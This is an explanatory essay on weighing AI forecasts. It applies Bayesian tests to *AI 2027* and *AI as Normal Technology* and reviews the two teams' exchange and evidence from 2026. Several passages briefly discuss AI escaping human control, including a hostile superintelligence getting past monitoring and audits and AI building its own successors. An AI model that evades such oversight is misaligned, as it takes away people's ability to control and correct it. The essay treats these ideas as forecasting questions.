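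The second event fits *AI 2027* well in hindsight, but it is weak evidence for the fast account because almost everyone expected it. The last event would be far stronger evidence, even though it had only a 30% chance under the fast account, because it had almost no chance under the slow one.

A reader doesn't always have to invent the slower-progress predictions she compares a scenario with, because she can sometimes use published forecasts. The forecasters Epoch AI studied underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue for 2025 by nearly half, so a scenario's correct revenue prediction deserves more credit than a prediction that everyone got right.

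The last row also assumes that the speed-up really happened. If she knows only that METR reported one, and she uses the same 60% and 10% for METR's reliability as before, the chances of such a report are 25% on the fast account and 11.5% on the slow one. The ratio falls from 10 to 2.2, and her 20% rises to 35%. The same calculation should include misses. The weak scores on SWE-bench were more likely on a slow account than on that of *AI 2027*, so they should have moved her toward the slow account in 2025.

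### Why early hits don't choose between the endings

Both endings of *AI 2027* rest on the same premises up to the committee's vote, as the earlier worked example showed. Anything that happens before the vote is therefore equally likely under either ending (a likelihood ratio of 1), so even if every prediction through 2026 came true, that wouldn't help a reader judge which ending to expect.

If, after the events of 2026, she raises her probability for the first premise, automated programming in 2027, from 20% to 60%, the probability of the race ending rises from 2.3% to 7% and that of the hopeful ending from 1% to 3%.

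Even the second premise, a fast takeoff, should move less than the first. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, since AI is better at research than he had realised and improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards, which requires the feedback to keep getting stronger without more computing power. A doubling of progress rules out the strictest view, that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up. It doesn't rule out the shortage starting to matter later, which he had always thought more plausible. If the reader raises the takeoff premise from 40% to 50%, the race ending's probability reaches about 9%.

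To judge the endings, she needs evidence about the vote and its consequences, such as whether a company slows down when its own staff report warning signs, or whether a slowdown of a few months fixes anything. One prediction graded in February is relevant. It put rivals three to nine months behind the leading company, but they were two months behind. In the hopeful ending, the leading company can pause for a while and keep its lead. With a two-month gap, a pause on its own would end that lead much sooner, so the result counts slightly in favour of the race ending.

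## The same tests applied to a slow-progress account

Most of the worked examples so far have used *AI 2027*. If the corrections only made alarming texts look less likely, they would just be a way of discounting bad news. *AI as Normal Technology* is a good next test because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change and many readers find their essay reassuring.

### Five premises

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI will take decades to transform the economy, and that people can stay in control of it. They start by separating several stages that the phrase "AI progress" lumps together. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of World Bank slides with the same title as the essay, lays them out roughly like this:

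| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps professionals | AI can be capable without being reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and safety matters |
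| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

The conclusion depends on five premises:

- *AI affects society mainly when people use it.* Argued. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.
- *People and organisations adopt technology slowly.* Argued from history. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines.
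- *Better AI won't remove these limits.* Partly argued, mostly assumed. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades because nobody could safely let them learn by crashing.
- *People keep control.* Partly argued. Among self-driving companies, the careful Waymo did well while the more reckless Cruise and Uber failed. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media companies faced much weaker pressure to be safe.
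- *AI is similar enough to past technologies for the old patterns to apply.* Assumed. They say so openly, and add that specific evidence to the contrary would change the picture.

A reader who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance and multiplies them as if they were independent gets 33%, but this repeats the mistake Marcus made with *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale", so the premises tend to be true or false together. If the last premise has an 80% chance, and each of the others has a 95% chance given that the last one is true, the product is 65%.

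Change could also be slow for other reasons, such as a war that halts chip production. If change is slow anyway in a quarter of the remaining 35% of cases, the total probability of slow change rises to 74%. As with the alarming scenario, the outcome is more likely than this account of it.

### How it found its readers

The essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027* by coincidence, and its authors say good timing was a big part of its success. Interest surged again in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, and in one month the New York Times ran three opinion pieces discussing the essay in depth.

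Narayanan and Kapoor found this surge strange. They had predicted that AI's effects would come slowly even if its abilities kept improving rapidly, so one disappointing model was no reason to agree with them. The essay's popularity in those months is therefore better evidence about the public mood than about whether the essay is right.

### What the essay leaves thin

The biggest gap in *AI as Normal Technology* is its treatment of AI that speeds up AI research, which gets only a short passage. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that self-improvement might make progress in methods arbitrarily fast, but think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They stop there because they believe their conclusion holds either way. That conclusion therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that better AI won't remove the limits on its use.

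A page of the missing slow-progress scenario could begin inside an AI company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code themselves to using agents that write and edit entire files. An AI company can try a new tool without the committee approval a hospital would need, and its staff need little training in AI. Anthropic warns that if AI systems can fully build their own successors, people may be more likely to lose control of them. The scenario would then have to show whether slow adoption elsewhere still protects people.

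Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. This is a reasonable limit for an essay, but readers who come away thinking that AI arms races are manageable have seen no argument about military ones.

The slow-progress account also stops at the world of advanced AI it describes, and compares looking further with trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Looking further may indeed be futile. But some readers will remember only the part of the future the account describes, which is the more comfortable part.

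### The reply from the AI 2027 team

A few months later, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project's main objection is that it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, after which most claims about what AI can't do would stop mattering. The reply also makes several narrower objections.

*Adoption.* The essay notes that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical tools. The AI Futures Project thinks these are the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors can consult a chatbot without waiting for their hospital to buy anything, and one study found that 76% of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In the *AI 2027* story, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armies.

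Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in months. The slow pace may therefore reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from real-world data, and that efficiency could improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The team replies that people keep breaking records, so there is no reason to think today's best performers are near the limit of what is possible.

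Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with many layers of ordinary protection, such as monitoring, audits and limited access. The team agrees that these could work for weaker AI, but compares a hostile superintelligence to a national intelligence agency, which could get past a good password.

The essay calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. The team objects that policymakers still have to prepare for it, just as they should have prepared for COVID-19 before they were certain it would spread worldwide.

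The objection about adoption is strongest for AI companies, which the essay hardly discusses, and weaker for doctors. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Many others used AI for tasks like transcribing notes. The 76% and the 12% measure different kinds of use, so a reader needs to know what the doctors used AI for before drawing conclusions from either.

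The objection about learning shows only that the limit might move. Nobody can conclude from the teenager that it will move soon.

### What the authors have said since

In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said the reply mostly talked past them. They don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, where better technical design can't remove them. But they added in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. So self-improvement matters to their argument too, even though they say it isn't a crux for them.

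They also restated their thesis as a claim about causes. A long chain of steps separates new capabilities from effects on society, and this gives people many chances to intervene. They call this "almost tautological" to those who share their view. It is hard to deny, but it leaves open how long the steps take. A reader could accept every step and still expect them to take five years in total. The prediction of decades depends on the historical comparison.

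In November 2025 both teams signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. Both teams agreed on two points:

- Before strong AGI exists, AI will be a more or less normal technology.
- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

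The second point gave readers something they could check, which the original essay's "median outcome" didn't provide.

The authors gave self-improvement only a short passage in 2025, but they have since paid it more attention. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He devoted one of the talk's three parts to why he isn't losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will gather evidence on, among other things, the prospects of self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do, and want alignment to be only one of many defences.

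### Past technologies as a reference class

The essay names electricity, computers and the internet as technologies that took several decades to spread through the economy. With three slow cases out of three, Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance that the next such technology will also be slow. That's a decent starting point, but three cases are too few to justify much more confidence.

A reader then has to adjust for differences between AI and earlier technologies. Electricity needed cables and computers were expensive, while a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor used to think that AI adoption only *felt* faster than earlier waves because people always overrate the change they are living through. In their guide, they said this was wrong. They now think it feels faster because people have to decide about each new tool as soon as they hear of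 it, but they still think instant access has made adoption only slightly faster. Someone who thinks instant access halves the odds of slow change would go from 4:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on LessWrong, objects to classing AI with earlier technologies. It argues that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't mean AI resembles those technologies. This is a fair point, because even if AI belongs to a different class, its early years are when it would look most like them.

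The essay is also inconsistent about reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI risk partly because no useful reference class exists, yet they use past technologies to predict how fast AI will spread. They could reply that we know how technologies spread but have never seen an AI catastrophe. That would defend their prediction about how fast ordinary businesses will adopt AI, but it would also mean that past technologies are a poor guide to whether people would keep control of an AI far more capable than today's.

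Being in the class isn't especially comforting anyway. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that, given the history in the essay, "normal" includes financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and a chaotic period before safety rules catch up.

A Forecasting Research Institute panel partly supports the slow-progress account. Just over half of its experts expected AI's impact to rank with electricity's, but by 2040, which would be much faster than electricity reached that level of impact.

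### Evidence from 2026

AI's abilities have grown very quickly since the essay came out. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that one of its models, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that experts had spent two years checking for flaws.

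These results are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than they seem, because their argument allows for rapid progress in methods. But in the joint statement, both teams expected that AI still wouldn't independently discover new science by early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, AI did this within a year. Both teams made the same mistake, so it doesn't favour either of them.

The employment studies look more like the world of the essay:

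- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found no widespread displacement in August 2026. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
- In France, the central bank found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.
- In Canada, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young people's hiring also fell in jobs that AI hardly touches.

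The studies disagree about how much AI has hurt young workers, but none found a broad collapse in employment. In an older example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a particular skill at which radiologists beat AI.

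Medicine also shows the kind of cautious adoption the essay predicts. In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments, and a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. After that, oversight loosens in stages. One reason for this caution is that AI can be right most of the time and still be unreliable. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that recommends measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

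However, the employment studies do little to separate the two views. Both teams expected that people would still do most jobs in the years before strong AGI, so stable employment is as consistent with *AI 2027* as with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Treating these studies as proof of the slow account is the same mistake as treating the Riemann proof as proof of the fast one.

The essay's two predictions about human limits are more useful here. In forecasting, the ten best AI bots effectively tied with professionals in a summer 2026 contest. A tie isn't a meaningful win, so the prediction holds for now, but a small improvement in the bots could contradict it. In persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrower.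 It covered only persuading people to act against their own interests, and they had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly. The findings therefore don't contradict their exact prediction, but the idea behind it seems weaker, since human persuaders may not be as close to the limit as they assumed.

The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's account is METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI itself. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. The speed-up falls short of full self-improvement, and it happened inside a company, before the stages their argument depends on. Still, a reader who gives their account a 65% chance of being right, and thinks METR's report was 1.5 times as likely if the account is wrong, should lower that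 estimate to about 55%.

### What a reassured reader should record

A reassuring essay can also move beliefs further than its arguments justify. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that the number of American programmers will fall by a fifth by the end of 2028. After reading the essay, she lowers her estimate to 12%. She had never considered how long companies take to reorganise, and she thinks this argument justifies lowering her estimate by 5 points. She has no reason for the other 8, so her estimate should be 20%.

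She should also include a question about a topic the essay barely covers, such as whether an independent investigation will find before 2028 that AI has tripled the pace of a company's AI research. If that estimate also falls, from 30% to 20%, the essay's calm tone has lowered it, and she probably can't point to an argument for the change.

The movement test can miss large changes in small probabilities. A fall from 5% to 1% in the chance of a catastrophe would barely register, but it cuts the odds to about a fifth, so she should be able to name evidence that is five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Her rival page should describe a fast future she finds believable, perhaps one in which AI companies automate their research while hospitals and courts carry on much as before.

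The experiments on vivid stories didn't test calm essays, so nobody knows how strong this effect is, but there are reasons to expect one. A future that resembles the present is easy to picture, which can make it seem more likely. It is also usually the right forecast for next year, which makes it harder to notice when it's wrong. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a camp of "base-raters" who doubted the worst predictions about the new coronavirus, partly because the world doesn't usually change quickly. The AI Futures Project uses them as a warning, though it admits that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded.

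Cautious predictions about AI have also aged badly. As 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later he tried some newer agents and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The forecaster who wrote *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted in mid-January the length of software tasks AI could complete that year, and the prediction already looked too conservative by early March. The forecaster had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and by the summer that was in doubt.

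The title "AI as Normal Technology" may itself affect readers. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell praises it as fit for a bumper sticker and expects people to misinterpret it, though constructively. In her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), the education writer Audrey Watters also examines the rhetoric of the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the essay, suspect that the title misled some readers and say that in an ideal world they would have called it "AI as Technology". They insist that they never meant there was nothing to worry about, so a reader who feels calmer because of the title is drawing reassurance that they didn't intend to give.

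### Results of each test

| Test | Result for *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|
| Premises | History supports slow adoption. That better AI won't remove the limits is mostly an assumption. |
| Selection | Lucky timing and disappointment with GPT-5 helped it spread, so its popularity is weak evidence. |
| Missing branches | AI that speeds up AI research gets a short passage, and military AI gets no analysis. |
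| Change of belief | A reader should reverse any fall in her estimates that she can't trace to an argument, especially on topics the essay barely covers. |
| Base rate | Three past technologies give about an 80% chance of slow change, or 67% after one plausible adjustment. |
| Expert panel | Most experts expect an impact on the scale of electricity's, but by 2040. |
| Quantitative model | The authors give no equations or probabilities, so a reader can't change one assumption and recalculate. |
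| Later events | Employment and medicine fit the account but also fit its rival. Faster AI research counts against it, and the advances in mathematics count for little either way. |
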